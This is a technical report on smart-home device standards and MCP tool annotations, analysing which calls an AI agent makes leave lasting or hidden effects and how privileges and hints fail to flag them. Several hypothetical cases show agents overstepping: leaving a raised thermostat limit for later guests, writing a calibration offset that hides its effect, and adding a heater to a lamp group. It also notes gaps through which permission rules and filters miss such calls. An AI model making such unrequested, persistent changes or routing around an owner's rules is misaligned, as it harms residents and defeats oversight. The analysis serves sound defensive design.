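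The lamp's Options attribute offers the same choice between one command and all later ones. By default, a lamp that is off ignores the MoveToLevel command. A sender can override this for a single command, so that the lamp stores the new brightness for the next time it comes on. If the sender changes Options instead, the lamp stores the brightness from every later MoveToLevel it receives while off, including any from an app's brightness slider. The Connectivity Standards Alliance intends Options to change only during device setup.

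### Setpoint limits on a thermostat

A Matter thermostat can have limits on how high or low people may set the heating and cooling. These limits are stricter than the manufacturer's own, and a landlord might use them to save energy.

Suppose the owner of a holiday flat has set MaxHeatSetpointLimit to 22°C, and a guest asks an agent for 24°C. The thermostat rejects the setpoint with an error. To carry out the request, the agent could raise the limit to 24°C and try again. When the guest leaves, the setpoint goes back to 20°C, but the limit stays at 24°C for later guests.

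Changing a limit can also move a setpoint. If the new limit conflicts with existing setpoints, the thermostat adjusts them by the smallest amount that removes the conflict, according to Matter.js. Suppose a thermostat heats to 21°C when people are at home and 12°C when they are out. During a grandparent's visit, someone asks an agent never to let the heating go below 18°C. The agent writes 18°C to MinHeatSetpointLimit, and the thermostat raises the setpoint for an empty home from 12°C to 18°C. When the visit ends, the agent puts the limit back to 7°C. The 18°C setpoint doesn't conflict with that limit, so it stays in place and the thermostat keeps heating the home to 18°C when everyone is out.

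To undo the change, the agent needs the old setpoints as well as the old limit.

### A calibration offset of 2°C

LocalTemperatureCalibration corrects a temperature sensor that reads too high or too low. The thermostat adds the offset to each measurement before it uses, displays or reports the result:

reported temperature = measured temperature + offset

Suppose the sensor is accurate, but someone sitting by a draughty window tells an agent that the room is colder than the thermostat shows. The agent writes an offset of −2°C. For simplicity, assume the heating runs whenever the reported temperature is below the setpoint of 21°C.

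| Measured | Reported with no offset | Heating | Reported with −2°C | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19°C | 19°C | On | 17°C | On |
| 21°C | 21°C | Off | 19°C | On |
| 22°C | 22°C | Off | 20°C | On |
| 23°C | 23°C | Off | 21°C | Off |

The heating now stops at the setpoint minus the offset, 21 − (−2) = 23°C. The displayed setpoint stays at 21°C. The displayed room temperature drops by two degrees when the agent writes the offset, but returns to 21°C once the room has warmed up, so everything looks normal. The thermostat's record of its last setpoint change doesn't reveal the offset either, because the setpoint hasn't changed.

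An offset of +2°C has the opposite effect. A setpoint of 7°C, meant to protect the pipes in an empty house, then lets the temperature fall to 5°C.

Anything else that uses the reported temperature is wrong by the same amount. A hub automation set to start a fan at 26°C now waits until the room is at 28°C. The offset can also trigger emergency heat too early. For example, a thermostat might turn on emergency heat when the room is at least 3°C below the setpoint. If the setpoint is 21°C and the room is at 19.5°C, the real gap is 1.5°C, but the thermostat calculates 3.5°C and turns on emergency heat.

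### Why a successful check can miss the mistake

If an agent writes 1 to StartUpOnOff and then reads it, it will get 1 back. This confirms that the device stored the value, but not that the person wanted a heater to start after every power cut. Looking at the device doesn't help, because the new setting hasn't changed what it's doing. A change to OnLevel also has no visible effect until someone next turns on the lamp.

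Reading a value back is still worthwhile, particularly for calibration. If an agent writes an offset outside a thermostat's supported range, the thermostat returns a success code and stores the nearest permitted value. Revision 7 of the Connectivity Standards Alliance's thermostat cluster allows offsets of up to 2.5°C in either direction. On a thermostat with that range, an agent asked to set an offset of −4°C could report success when the actual offset is −2.5°C.

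### Classes of the calls

| Call | What ends the effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain On, StartUpOnOff null | The next Off | State-only |
| Changing StartUpOnOff or StartUpCurrentLevel | Someone writes the old value back | Dormant |
| Changing OnLevel or OnTransitionTime | Someone writes the old value back | Dormant |
| MoveToLevel on a dark lamp, with a one-time override | The next brightness command | State-only |
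| Changing a setpoint limit | Someone writes the old limit back | Dormant |
| The setpoint that moves because of a new limit | The next command for that setpoint | State-only |
| Changing the calibration offset | Someone writes the old offset back | Open-ended |

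## Bindings between devices

A binding is an entry in one device that makes it send its commands directly to another, whereas a stored default, such as a power-on setting, affects only the device that keeps it. Once a wall switch has an entry for a lamp, the switch sends a command to the lamp at each press without going through the hub or the agent that wrote the entry.

### Two writes for one switch

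A Matter binding works only if both devices have an entry. The switch needs one that names the lamp, and the lamp needs one in its access list that lets the switch operate it. Suppose the switch is device 7 on the home's Matter network, the lamp is device 12, and the hub is an administrator of both. To connect them, an agent has the hub make two writes:

| | Write to the lamp | Write to the switch |
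|---|---|---|
| List that changes | Access list | Binding list |
| New entry | Device 7 has the Operate privilege for the On/Off cluster | On/Off commands go to device 12, endpoint 1 |
| Privilege the hub needs | Administer | Manage |
| Result if this is the only write | A press does nothing, because the switch has no address to send to | The switch sends its command, and the lamp rejects it |

An endpoint is a numbered part of a device, such as one socket of a double plug. The standard's reference code lacked the Manage requirement until Litvin helped add it in *Change `Binding Cluster` to match spec*.

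When someone presses the switch, the following happens:

1. The switch looks in its binding list for an entry that covers the On/Off cluster.
2. It opens a secure session with device 12.
3. It sends a command, such as Toggle.
4. The lamp finds device 7 in its access list and carries out the command.

If either entry is missing, the lamp doesn't react to the switch. This can happen even when the binding write returns a success code. According to Matter.js, a binding "does not require that the relationship exists", so the switch can store an entry for a lamp that will reject its commands.

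Removing only one of the entries leaves the other in place. Suppose an agent deletes the switch's entry, asks the owner to press the switch, and reports that the link is gone. The lamp still allows the switch to operate it, so anyone with the Manage privilege on the switch can later restore the link. If the agent deletes the lamp's entry instead, the switch keeps sending commands that the lamp rejects. Those commands will work again if someone later gives the switch access. This could happen by accident because, according to the Matter SDK guide, an access entry that lists no devices applies to every device that connects in the same way.

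The access entry can also allow more than the binding uses. In Project CHIP's *Matter ESP32 Light-switch Example*, the binding covers only the On/Off cluster, but the access entry gives the switch the Operate privilege for the whole lamp, so the lamp would also accept brightness commands and scene recalls from the switch. Limiting the access entry to On/Off, as in the table, prevents this.

### Replacing a whole list by mistake

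An agent that adds a binding can delete others, because writing to a switch's binding list can replace the whole list. In the forum thread *light switch binding with light bulb questions*, the advice for removing a switch's bindings is to write an empty list, and a switch that controls several lamps needs all of them in the same write. If a switch already controls the stair lamp and an agent writes a list containing only the hall lamp, the switch stops controlling the stair lamp.

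A mistake in the access list can be worse. The Matter SDK tools also write this list as a whole, so an agent that writes only the switch's entry could lock the hub out of the lamp. The lamp applies the entries as it processes them, so the guide warns administrators to put their own Administer entry first, or they may lose access partway through. The agent should read both lists first, keep a copy, and write back the old entries along with the new one.

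A Matter device has to support only three access entries per fabric, each with up to four devices. The hub uses one entry, so an agent that creates a separate entry for every switch could run out after two switches.

### Zigbee bindings and Z-Wave associations

Zigbee, an older low-power radio standard for home devices, also has bindings. Each device has its own binding table, and a binding works in one direction only, according to STMicroelectronics' *Zigbee Binding*. Digi's *Binding transmissions* explains that a device sending a command through a binding looks up the endpoint and cluster in its table to find the destinations. Another device can ask it over the network to add or remove an entry, and Silicon Labs' *Binding Table* lists a function for each request.

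Zigbee2MQTT is a program that connects Zigbee devices to a hub. Its documentation page *Binding* describes how to bind a remote to a lamp with a single request, without a separate step to give the remote access. By default, the request binds every cluster the program supports for the two devices. In the page's example, the remote gets control of scenes and brightness as well as switching. To bind only switching, an agent has to name that cluster in the request.

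Z-Wave, another radio standard for homes, calls these links associations, and here too the sender stores them. For a wall switch to control a bulb, someone creates the association in the switch, according to Silicon Labs' *(Multi Channel) Association*. A device can have several association groups, each listing the devices it contacts for particular events. In Silicon Labs' *Z-Wave Association Basics*, a temperature sensor uses group 1 to send readings to the hub and group 2 to control a relay. Group 1, the "Lifeline", also carries low-battery and tamper warnings.

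An agent that clears every association to remove one link would therefore also stop these warnings. Other associations may protect the home. HomeSeer's *Manage Associations* gives the example of a leak sensor that closes a water valve. If an agent deletes that association, the residents may not notice until the next leak.

### Joining a group

A binding can also name a group instead of a single device. A reply in *Scenes Cluster Client on Matter Remote Controller* describes how to connect a remote this way by adding the target device and the remote to the same group, then writing a binding that contains only the group's number. The remote sends one message to the group, and every member that accepts the message acts on it.

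Suppose a bedroom button controls group 3, which contains the downstairs lamps. Someone going out asks an agent to turn off the lamps and a fan heater. The agent adds the heater's plug to group 3 so that one Off message reaches everything, and the lamps and heater turn off. The next morning someone presses the bedroom button to light the lamps, and the heater turns on too.

Nobody has changed the button, and its message contains no reference to the heater. Its binding list still has only group 3 in it. To find out what the button controls, someone has to check the group membership of every device in the home. A Z-Wave association group is easier to check because the sender stores the list of devices.

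In Matter, the heater's plug also needs an access entry that lets group 3 operate it. The entry is for the group rather than the button, so any device that can send commands to the group can operate the plug. If the plug already has such an entry, it only needs to join the group.

A permission rule that forbids bindings might not stop the agent from adding the plug to a group. In Zigbee, for example, binding tables and group tables have different commands, according to Digi's *XBee/XBee-PRO ZB RF Modules*. A rule that blocks only Bind requests would therefore allow the group command.

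Using a group for one evening can be hard to undo, because RemoveGroup also deletes the group's scenes from a Matter lamp. In the light-switch sample in Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter*, writing the group table on the devices also blocks commands to individual devices, and the documentation recommends a factory reset to return to the original state. Products based on other code may behave differently, so this is worth including in a bench test.

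### A standing ability to act

A binding lets another device act repeatedly, as long as both devices work and the entries remain. Zigbee2MQTT lists this as an advantage because a bound remote still works when the hub software or the Zigbee coordinator (the radio that manages the network) is down. A household that wants its hall light to work during a hub failure has good reason to use a binding.

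The hub also can't stop a command that doesn't pass through it. Suppose the owner sets a hub rule to keep the hall light on while a visitor who falls easily is staying. The rule can block Off commands from the agent, but a switch bound to the light can still turn it off. The hub could turn the light back on if it receives a report that the light has changed.

Not every lamp reports its changes to the hub. When Zigbee2MQTT creates a binding, it tries to set up this reporting, but its documentation lists no support for it on GLEDOPTO lamps, whereas IKEA lamps report switching, brightness and colour. If a lamp doesn't report and the hub doesn't poll it, the hub may show the hall light as on when it is off. An agent that relies on the hub's record would then give the wrong answer. Even when the lamp does report, its new state alone doesn't identify the switch that caused the change.

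There may also be no record of who created the binding. The Binding cluster, like the On/Off cluster, has no events in the Matter 1.3 definition, which Matter.js reproduces in *Binding.Cluster*.

The entry also doesn't show what will trigger a command. Silicon Labs' *Binding* describes an occupancy sensor that may send On when a room is occupied and Off when it is empty, or the other way round. This depends on the sensor's firmware, so an agent should test the sensor before leaving it in control of a lamp.

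Some bindings send readings instead of commands. Matter-smarthome's *What is a Matter Binding?* describes an Eve radiator controller that receives the room temperature from a separate sensor. If someone moves that sensor from a cold bedroom to a warm kitchen, the controller may heat the bedroom too little, even though its setpoint hasn't changed.

### "Make this button turn off the hall light"

To carry out this request, an agent can watch for each press and send Off itself, create a hub automation that does so, or write a binding. The table applies to a Matter button that supports bindings and an agent that reaches both devices through the hub.

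| | Agent relays each press | Hub automation | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains | An instruction in the agent's software | A rule in the hub | An entry in the button and one in the lamp |
| What a press sends | Off | Off | Whatever the button's firmware sends, such as Toggle |
| If the agent stops | The button does nothing | The button works | The button works |
| If the hub stops | The button does nothing | The button does nothing | The button works |
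| Where the owner can find it | In the agent's software, if it shows such instructions | In the hub's list of automations | In the two devices' lists, if an app shows them |
| How to remove it | Delete the instruction or shut down the agent | Delete the rule | Rewrite both lists without the entries |

The binding may not do what the person asked. On Nordic Semiconductor's sample switch, a short press reverses the lamp's state and a long press changes its brightness. Pressing a button like this when the hall light is off turns the light on. The hub automation sends only Off, and the owner can find and delete it without knowing anything about Matter. The automation suits this request better, unless the button has to work while the hub is down.

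Relaying each button press through the agent makes sense for a short trial, since shutting down the agent ends the relaying. It is a poor choice for a permanent button because each press depends on the agent as well as the hub.

Many agents can't write a binding. Home Assistant's *Matter* lists eight special actions for Matter devices, seven for locks and one for water heaters, but none for bindings. Home Assistant's separate Matter Server can create bindings, although a user in the forum thread *Device to Device Bindings & Matter Survey* finds its interface awkward and offers an add-on to simplify it. In 2025, according to matter-smarthome, Amazon, Apple, Google and SmartThings didn't offer bindings in their systems, while Eve and the lamp maker Lifx set them up through their own apps.

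This could change without much notice. Google's *Binding*, a reference page for Home platform developers, now marks bindings as something a program can update. Whether an agent can create a binding also depends on the button. Users in *Ikea matter devices direct binding/dimming* report that several new IKEA Matter devices, including the BILRESA remote, have no Binding cluster. An agent would have to use a hub automation for those.

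Removing a binding may require someone to be at home. A battery-powered remote sleeps most of the time, which according to Zigbee2MQTT is the usual reason a request to bind or unbind one fails. Pressing a button on the remote just before sending the request wakes it. If everyone is away, an agent may be unable to remove a Zigbee binding. With a Matter binding, the agent can still delete the remote's access entry from the lamp, which normally has mains power. The lamp then rejects the remote's commands, and the agent can remove the binding entry stored on the remote once someone is there to wake it.

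### Classes of the writes

| Write | What ends the effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Binding entry in a Matter switch | Someone removes the entry | Delegating |
| Access entry for the switch in a Matter lamp | Someone removes the entry | Delegating |
| Zigbee binding between a remote and a lamp | Someone unbinds them | Delegating |
| Z-Wave association between a switch and a lamp | Someone removes the association | Delegating |
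| Adding a device to a group that a button already controls | Someone takes the device out of the group | Delegating |
| Adding a device to a new group that nothing else uses | Someone takes the device out of the group | Dormant |
| Deleting someone else's binding | Someone writes the entry back | Dormant |
| Hub automation that sends Off after each press | Someone deletes the rule | Delegating |
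| Instruction in the agent's software to relay each press | Someone deletes it or shuts down the agent | Dormant |

Each half of a Matter binding counts as delegating even without the other half, because one more write, possibly by someone else, would complete the link. The relay instruction counts only as dormant, because the button can't control the lamp without the agent.

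## How well access levels in device standards track lasting effects

In Matter, turning on a lamp needs the Operate privilege, while writing a binding needs Manage. If every call with a lasting effect needed Manage and every other call needed only Operate, an owner could skip bench tests, let an agent send any call that Operate allows, and have it ask before sending any others.

The standard's definitions reserve the Manage privilege for persistent configuration, so access levels might track lasting effects. Comparing the privilege each call needs with the call's class shows how closely they match.

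### Sixteen calls and their privileges

A call's required privilege matches its effect if the call is state-only and requires Operate, or if it belongs to any of the other four classes and requires Manage. In the table, a "miss" is a call that has a lasting effect but requires only Operate. A "false alarm" is a call that requires Manage but has no lasting effect.

| Call | Privilege | Class | Result |
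|---|---|---|---|
| On | Operate | State-only | Right |
| Writing StartUpOnOff | Manage | Dormant | Right |
| OnWithTimedOff | Operate | Self-ending | Miss |
| Writing 65,535 to OnTime during a timed run | Operate | Open-ended | Miss |
| RecallScene on a lamp | Operate | State-only | Right |
| RecallScene that changes a thermostat's mode | Operate | Open-ended | Miss |
| StoreScene | Manage | Dormant | Right |
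| Writing the occupied heating setpoint | Operate | State-only | Right |
| Writing the unoccupied heating setpoint while someone is at home | Operate | Dormant | Miss |
| SetActiveScheduleRequest | Operate | Open-ended | Miss |
| Writing SystemMode | Manage | Open-ended | Right |
| Turning on a hold with no duration | Manage | Open-ended | Right |
| Writing the calibration offset | Manage | Open-ended | Right |
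| Writing a binding | Manage | Delegating | Right |
| Identify | Manage | No lasting effect | False alarm |
| Writing ControlSequenceOfOperation | Manage | No effect at all | False alarm |

Of the 16 calls in the sample, eleven have a lasting effect. The Manage privilege covers six of those eleven, along with two of the five calls that have no lasting effect. Access level and lasting effect therefore agree for nine of the 16 calls. The sample was chosen to span the main families of commands and to include calls that looked misplaced, so its error rate shouldn't be used as an estimate for Matter as a whole.

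A count without that bias covers all 17 commands and writable attributes in two clusters, On/Off and Scenes Management. On a lamp, the required privilege correctly indicates whether 13 of them have lasting effects. The other four have lasting effects that the privilege doesn't indicate. All four are in the On/Off cluster: OnWithTimedOff, writes to OnTime and OffWaitTime, and OffWithEffect, which can save a global scene.

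Most of the privileges come from the Connectivity Standards Alliance's cluster files. The privilege for bindings comes from Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF Connect SDK API* (2026), and the privilege for Identify comes from *Created a Silabs specific zap until we merge back with common lock*, a change to the standard's example code for door locks.

The thermostat rows need the most caution, because they follow revision 7 of the thermostat cluster and Matter 1.5.1 has revision 10. Matterbridge's *Matter 1.5.1* lists the changes since version 1.4.2, which had revision 9, and mentions no new privileges. It doesn't cover the changes between revisions 7 and 9. Anyone who relies on one of these rows should check it against the files for the Matter version their thermostat follows.

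### Lasting effects that need only Operate

SetActiveScheduleRequest is probably the most serious case of an access level failing to reflect a command's lasting effect. The command contains only the handle of a stored schedule, and the thermostat follows that schedule from then on.

Suppose a thermostat has two schedules, "Home" and "Away". On Friday a family leaves for the weekend and asks an agent to turn the heating down, so the agent activates "Away". On Sunday evening they return to a cold house and set 21°C by hand. The house warms up, but starts to cool again at the next step of the "Away" schedule. Restarting the thermostat doesn't help, because the active schedule's handle is non-volatile and is kept through a restart. "Away" stays active until someone activates "Home".

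Setting a two-hour hold requires Manage access, so an agent with only Operate access can't set one, even though it can switch the house to another schedule for the whole winter.

Matter requires Manage access to write schedules or presets or to store scenes, but only Operate access to choose among them. An agent with only Operate access therefore can't create a schedule that turns the heating off every night, but it can still leave the wrong schedule active.

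The same division explains why the access level for RecallScene doesn't reflect the command's lasting effects. Revision 7 of the Connectivity Standards Alliance's thermostat cluster marks SystemMode as a value that scenes can store. A client with only Operate access can't write "off" to SystemMode, but on a thermostat with a scene table it could recall a scene that sets SystemMode to "off". Someone with Manage access must have saved that scene first.

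The unoccupied setpoint is easy to overlook. If an agent raises it from 12°C to 18°C while the family is at home, the heating doesn't change until everyone goes out. Ordinary temperature adjustments at home change the occupied setpoint, so they leave the 18°C setting in place.

The occupied setpoint counts as right in the table because the next setpoint command or schedule step replaces it. This is generous, since on a thermostat with no active schedule the next setpoint command may be weeks away. If that case counts as a lasting effect, the tally becomes six misses and eight right answers. The same reasoning applies to the cooling setpoints, which also need only Operate.

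Revision 7 also allows a delayed effect on thermostats with an optional feature for queued presets, where SetActivePresetRequest can include a delay in minutes. The delay is a 16-bit number, so the change could come up to 45 days later, and the command still needs only Operate. In a hub, the same request would be an automation, which many owners don't let an agent create.

The timer misses generally matter less, because OnWithTimedOff and its guard period end by themselves within hours. But an agent can stop the countdown by writing 65,535 to OnTime, and the same privilege covers both the command and the write.

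Matter 1.6 offers a safer option for the family's weekend. According to the Matter Handbook, hubs and apps can now send a thermostat time-limited suggestions tied to its presets. The thermostat evaluates each suggestion against the user's preferences and recent manual changes, and can report why it didn't follow one. An agent using this feature has to check whether the thermostat accepted the suggestion, but doesn't have to remember to cancel it.

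### Harmless calls that need Manage

The Identify command makes a device signal which one it is, for example by blinking or beeping. An agent could use it before changing a plug's power-on setting, to have someone confirm that the blinking plug is the freezer's and not the heater's. An agent with only Operate access can't send Identify.

It can still start the signal by writing a duration in seconds to the cluster's IdentifyTime attribute. The lock example sets no special privilege for that write, so the default of Operate applies.

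The command's higher privilege may be related to its role in setting up devices. Matter's AddGroupIfIdentifying command adds a device to a group only while the device is signalling. *Added an example Refrigerator configuration to chef devices*, another change to the example code, shows that this command also needs Manage, as does RemoveAllGroups. The privileges work better here than a hub rule that forbids only bindings, because they also cover changes to groups.

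The ControlSequenceOfOperation attribute shows whether a thermostat can heat, cool or do both, and revision 7 requires the Manage privilege to write it. But in Matter 1.5.1, as Matter.js reproduces it, the thermostat must ignore any such write without reporting an error, for compatibility with existing thermostats. A permission system that asks the owner to approve this write would interrupt them over a command that has no effect.

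Some commands that only read data also need more than View. Commands need Operate by default, including ViewScene and GetSceneMembership in the scenes cluster. A monitoring program with View can therefore read a lamp's StartUpOnOff value but can't list its saved scenes. Operate would let it list the scenes, but would also let it recall them and turn the lamp on or off.

### Why the designers might keep these levels

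Requiring Manage for lasting changes that now need only a lower privilege would create new problems, because each privilege includes the ones below it. Suppose an office manager sets MaxHeatSetpointLimit to 22°C and lets the staff adjust the temperature below that. If changing the temperature setpoint needed Manage, everyone allowed to turn up the heating could also raise the limit.

Motion sensors would have the same problem. A sensor that turns on a lamp with OnWithTimedOff needs only Operate on that lamp. If the command needed Manage, the owner would have to give the sensor Manage, which would also let it rewrite the lamp's power-on setting and replace its scenes. A fault in a cheap sensor could then do more damage than it can now.

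Compatibility is another reason to keep the access levels unchanged. If a new version of the standard raised the privilege required for OnWithTimedOff, a lamp could start rejecting commands from its existing motion sensor after a software update. Many of the definitions are also older than Matter. For example, the scenes cluster is derived from a Zigbee predecessor, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's revision history.

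Small devices also have little room for finer-grained permissions, since Matter guarantees only three access entries per fabric. Separate permissions for timers, stored defaults and links to other devices wouldn't nest the way the current levels do, so a client might need several entries, and a lamp could run out of entries.

These are good reasons for access levels that separate residents from owners and installers, but an agent doesn't fit any of those roles well. A guest with Operate mostly uses the buttons in an app, and few apps are likely to have one that writes 65,535 to OnTime. An agent that composes its own calls can send anything Operate allows. A Manage requirement is therefore a fair sign that the agent should ask the owner before sending a call, but a call that requires only Operate may still be unsafe to send without asking.

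### Separate keys in Bluetooth Mesh

Bluetooth Mesh, a form of Bluetooth in which devices relay one another's messages, controls access with encryption keys instead of levels. Each device function belongs to a model, which works much like a cluster in Matter. The installer binds each model to one or more application keys, and the model accepts only messages encrypted with one of them.

Nordic Semiconductor's *Generic Power OnOff Server* describes how this works for a lamp's behaviour when power returns. The lamp has two models that share the same stored setting:

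- The Generic Power OnOff Server lets other devices read the setting but not change it.
- The Generic Power OnOff Setup Server lets them write it.

A lamp's power-on setting can be off, on or restore, which brings back the last known state. An installer can bind the ordinary models to a key that every wall switch has, and the Setup Server to a key that only the installer's phone has. An agent with only the wall switches' key can then turn the lamp on but can't change its power-on setting.

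(Nordic Semiconductor's software can wait before it saves these values to permanent memory. A bench test should therefore leave a pause between changing the setting and cutting the power, or the change may be lost.)

Bluetooth Mesh splits scene commands in the same way. Nordic Semiconductor's *Scene Server* describes an ordinary model that handles tasks such as listing scenes, and a separate Scene Setup Server that accepts other messages and can have its own key. Under the Bluetooth Mesh standard, the ordinary model recalls scenes and the Setup Server stores and deletes them, which matches Matter's division between RecallScene and StoreScene.

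Recalls could therefore cause the same problem here as in Matter. A Scene Server stores data for every model in its part of the device, so one recall can change several functions at once. Anyone who gives an agent the ordinary key should check what the saved scenes contain.

The keys have one advantage over Matter's levels: they don't nest. An installer can give a device the key for one set-up model without giving it the keys for all the others. But the standard allows separate keys without requiring them. If the installer binds the on/off model and the power-on set-up model to the same key, every wall switch and agent with that key can change the power-on setting.

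### How hubs and cloud services lose the distinction

Both systems check only the controller that contacts the device, which in most homes is the hub. On a Matter device, the hub's Administer privilege covers every call in the table, whether the owner or an agent requested it. The Joint Fabric in Matter 1.6 can increase the number of controllers with that privilege.

A hub can also combine both privileges in one action. In a copy of Home Assistant's code on sudo.is, the hub changes a thermostat's mode by writing SystemMode, which needs Manage. A comment in the code mentions calls that change the mode and the temperature together, though changing the temperature alone would need only Operate. An owner who lets an agent use this action to adjust the temperature therefore also lets it turn the heating off until someone turns it back on.

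Home Assistant's own permissions don't restore the distinction, because neither its "Device control" tools nor its "Home Assistant" tools match what Operate would allow.

ecobee's cloud interface has a similar gap within a single function. Permission to call setHold covers temporary and indefinite holds alike, unless something on the route also checks the holdType parameter.

Apps usually reach a manufacturer's cloud with a token, a credential that carries a list of permissions called scopes. A scope with a name like "control devices" might cover only switching, or it might also cover power-on settings and schedules, so someone has to test it on each platform. One test is to request a token with the narrowest scope that still turns a lamp on, then use it to try to change the lamp's power-on setting. If the service accepts the change, the scope allows both actions, and the owner needs another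 way to stop the agent from changing lasting settings.

On Matter devices, one way is to connect the agent as a separate controller instead of going through the hub. The Matter SDK guide shows how an administrator can add access entries for controllers that aren't administrators themselves. For a lamp, the owner could add two:

- Operate for the On/Off and brightness clusters
- View for the whole device

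If the agent then tries to write StartUpOnOff, the lamp itself rejects the write with the status "Access Denied". Together with the hub's own entry, this setup fills all three entry slots that a device has to provide. The agent's software must also work as a Matter controller, which takes more work than calling a hub.

This set-up doesn't help with the misses, because an access entry can't single out a command within a cluster. An owner who gives the agent Operate access to a thermostat so that it can change the temperature also lets it send SetActiveScheduleRequest.

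Matter does have a finer mechanism. In the lock example, the access control cluster has an optional feature for managed devices, with a list that can forbid individual commands or attribute writes. But controllers can only read this list, and an administrator who wants to change it has to ask the device's vendor for a review. The restrictions also apply to a whole fabric, so a ban on SetActiveScheduleRequest would affect the owner's app as well as the agent. A household that wants to block that command only for its agent has to do so in the hub or in the tool the agent calls.

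## What an AI agent's tool descriptions say about lasting effects

When an agent reaches the hub through MCP, each tool comes with a plain-text description, a schema that lists its parameters and, optionally, hints about its behaviour. The client, the program that runs the agent and sends its calls, can read these hints and decide whether to ask the owner first. If a hint showed how long an effect lasts, the client could allow a two-hour hold without asking and check with the owner before a permanent one.

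### The four behaviour hints in MCP

MCP has had four behaviour hints since March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* gives their definitions and the value a client should assume when a hint is missing:

- **readOnlyHint** is true if the tool doesn't create, change or delete anything. The default is false.
- **destructiveHint** is true if the tool can make destructive changes, and false if it only adds things. The default is true.
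- **idempotentHint** is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The default is false.
- **openWorldHint** is true if the tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside things, as a web search does. The default is true.

The defaults are worst-case values, so a light switch tool whose developer left out the hints looks as risky as a tool that deletes files. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, reports that many servers omit the hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

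A server can also give false hints, for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a server they trust. During the design discussion, one MCP developer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely, but the final rule lets each client decide how much weight to give those hints. According to the post, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust. That is reasonable for Home Assistant's own server, which already controls the owner's devices, but less so for a thermostat server that a stranger published last week.

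### The hints for holds and scenes

Suppose a hub has a tool named set_hold for a Matter thermostat. The tool takes a temperature and an optional number of minutes, and a call without minutes creates a hold that lasts indefinitely. The hub also has tools for the lamp commands On and StoreScene. The table shows the hints an honest developer might choose if each call could have its own hints.

| Call | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | What ends the effect |
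|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | False | False | True | False | The next Off |
| set_hold, 21°C for 120 minutes | False | False | False | False | 120 minutes pass |
| set_hold, 21°C, no minutes | False | False | True | False | Someone turns it off or changes the mode |
| StoreScene, unused identifiers | False | False | False | False | Someone removes or replaces the scene |
| StoreScene, identifiers in use | False | True | False | False | Someone writes the old entry back |

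Switching on a lamp and setting a permanent thermostat hold have the same four values in their tool descriptions. The two-hour hold has the same values as storing a new scene, which can stay in the lamp for years. A strict developer might label a hold destructive because it replaces the current setpoint, but that label would apply to both the two-hour and the permanent hold.

The idempotent column could even mislead a client. Repeating the two-hour hold while it is running restarts its 120 minutes, so the repeat has an additional effect. Repeating the permanent hold changes nothing. The hint tells a client whether it can safely send a call again after losing the reply, and for the permanent hold it can. A rule that allowed idempotent calls without asking would let the permanent hold through and stop the two-hour one. (A hold "until 20:00" would be idempotent too.)

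StoreScene isn't idempotent because it saves the lamp's current settings. If someone dims the lamp between two identical calls, the second call saves a different brightness.

In a tool's description, only a readOnlyHint set to true rules out lasting effects, because it means the tool changes nothing. But an agent limited to read-only tools also can't carry out one-time commands, such as turning on a lamp.

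MCP currently attaches hints to the tool, so one set has to cover every call. The developer has to mark set_hold as not idempotent because of the two-hour hold, and the client sees the same hints for both holds. The developer also has to mark StoreScene as destructive because it might overwrite a scene.

### Other places to put an end time

A tool's description can include what the hints leave out. Some tools create data on a server for later calls, such as a shopping basket. For these, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises developers to state in the description how long the data lasts, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". The model can then take that limit into account before creating a basket. The developer of set_hold could likewise write "Without minutes, the hold stays until someone cancels it". A model can interpret that sentence, but ordinary permission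 software can't reliably extract a rule from it.

The schema is easier for software to check. A developer can make the number of minutes a required parameter and set a maximum of 240, so that a call for a permanent hold fails. This is stricter than version 2 of ecobee's interface, which requires a hold type but still accepts "indefinite".

The tool's result could also include the hold's end time, since MCP lets a developer define the fields a result must contain. The agent would then know it without the second request that an ecobee requires. But the result arrives after the hold has started, so a client can't use it to decide whether to ask the user first.

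Some households may want a separate filter between the agent and the hub. A developer can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where the filter can read it without opening the rest of the message. If the minutes are marked this way, the header for a two-hour hold contains "120". A call without minutes sets a permanent hold and produces no such header, so the filter also has to block calls that lack it. A filter that checked only the value would miss those calls, just as a search for the word "indefinite" misses an ecobee call with no hold type.

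### SEP-1862 and hints for a single call

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes letting a client ask for hints about a particular call. Its example is a file tool that can both read and delete. The developer has to mark the whole tool as destructive, so a client may ask for confirmation even when the agent is only reading a file. The proposed method, tools/resolve, would let the client find out that such a call is harmless.

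For a hold, the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent chooses set_hold with 21°C and no minutes.
2. The client sends the tool's name and these arguments to the server with tools/resolve. The thermostat doesn't change.
3. The server returns the full definition of the tool, with hints for these arguments.
4. The client decides whether to ask the owner, and then sends the real call or drops it.

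In step 3, the server returns the values from the table: not read-only, not destructive, idempotent, not open-world. If the agent had requested a 120-minute hold, only the idempotent value would differ, and that difference doesn't show the client which hold is permanent.

The missing field is an end condition for the tool's effect, such as a time, an event like the next schedule step, or "until someone cancels it". The proposal has room for this field because the server returns a whole tool definition, and later versions of MCP could add information to it. SamMorrowDrums lists access rights, costs and rate limits as possible additions, but not the duration of an effect.

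The proposal would be more useful for StoreScene. Before an agent saved its reading light settings as scene 5 of group 1, the server could look up the lamp's scenes, find "Film" already stored under those numbers and return destructiveHint as true. If the numbers were unused, it would return false. The client could then warn the owner only when the command would overwrite a scene.

To give that answer, the server needs the device's current state. SamMorrowDrums wants replies within milliseconds, which is easy when the answer depends only on the arguments. A hub without an up-to-date copy of the lamp's scene table would have to query the lamp over the radio network, and someone could still save a scene between the reply and the real call.

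Clients could also skip the request. SamMorrowDrums explains that a client would have no use for the reply if it wasn't going to ask the user anyway, perhaps because the user had turned confirmations off. In a home with confirmations off, the client wouldn't read even an end condition unless it had another use for it, such as listing holds to cancel later.

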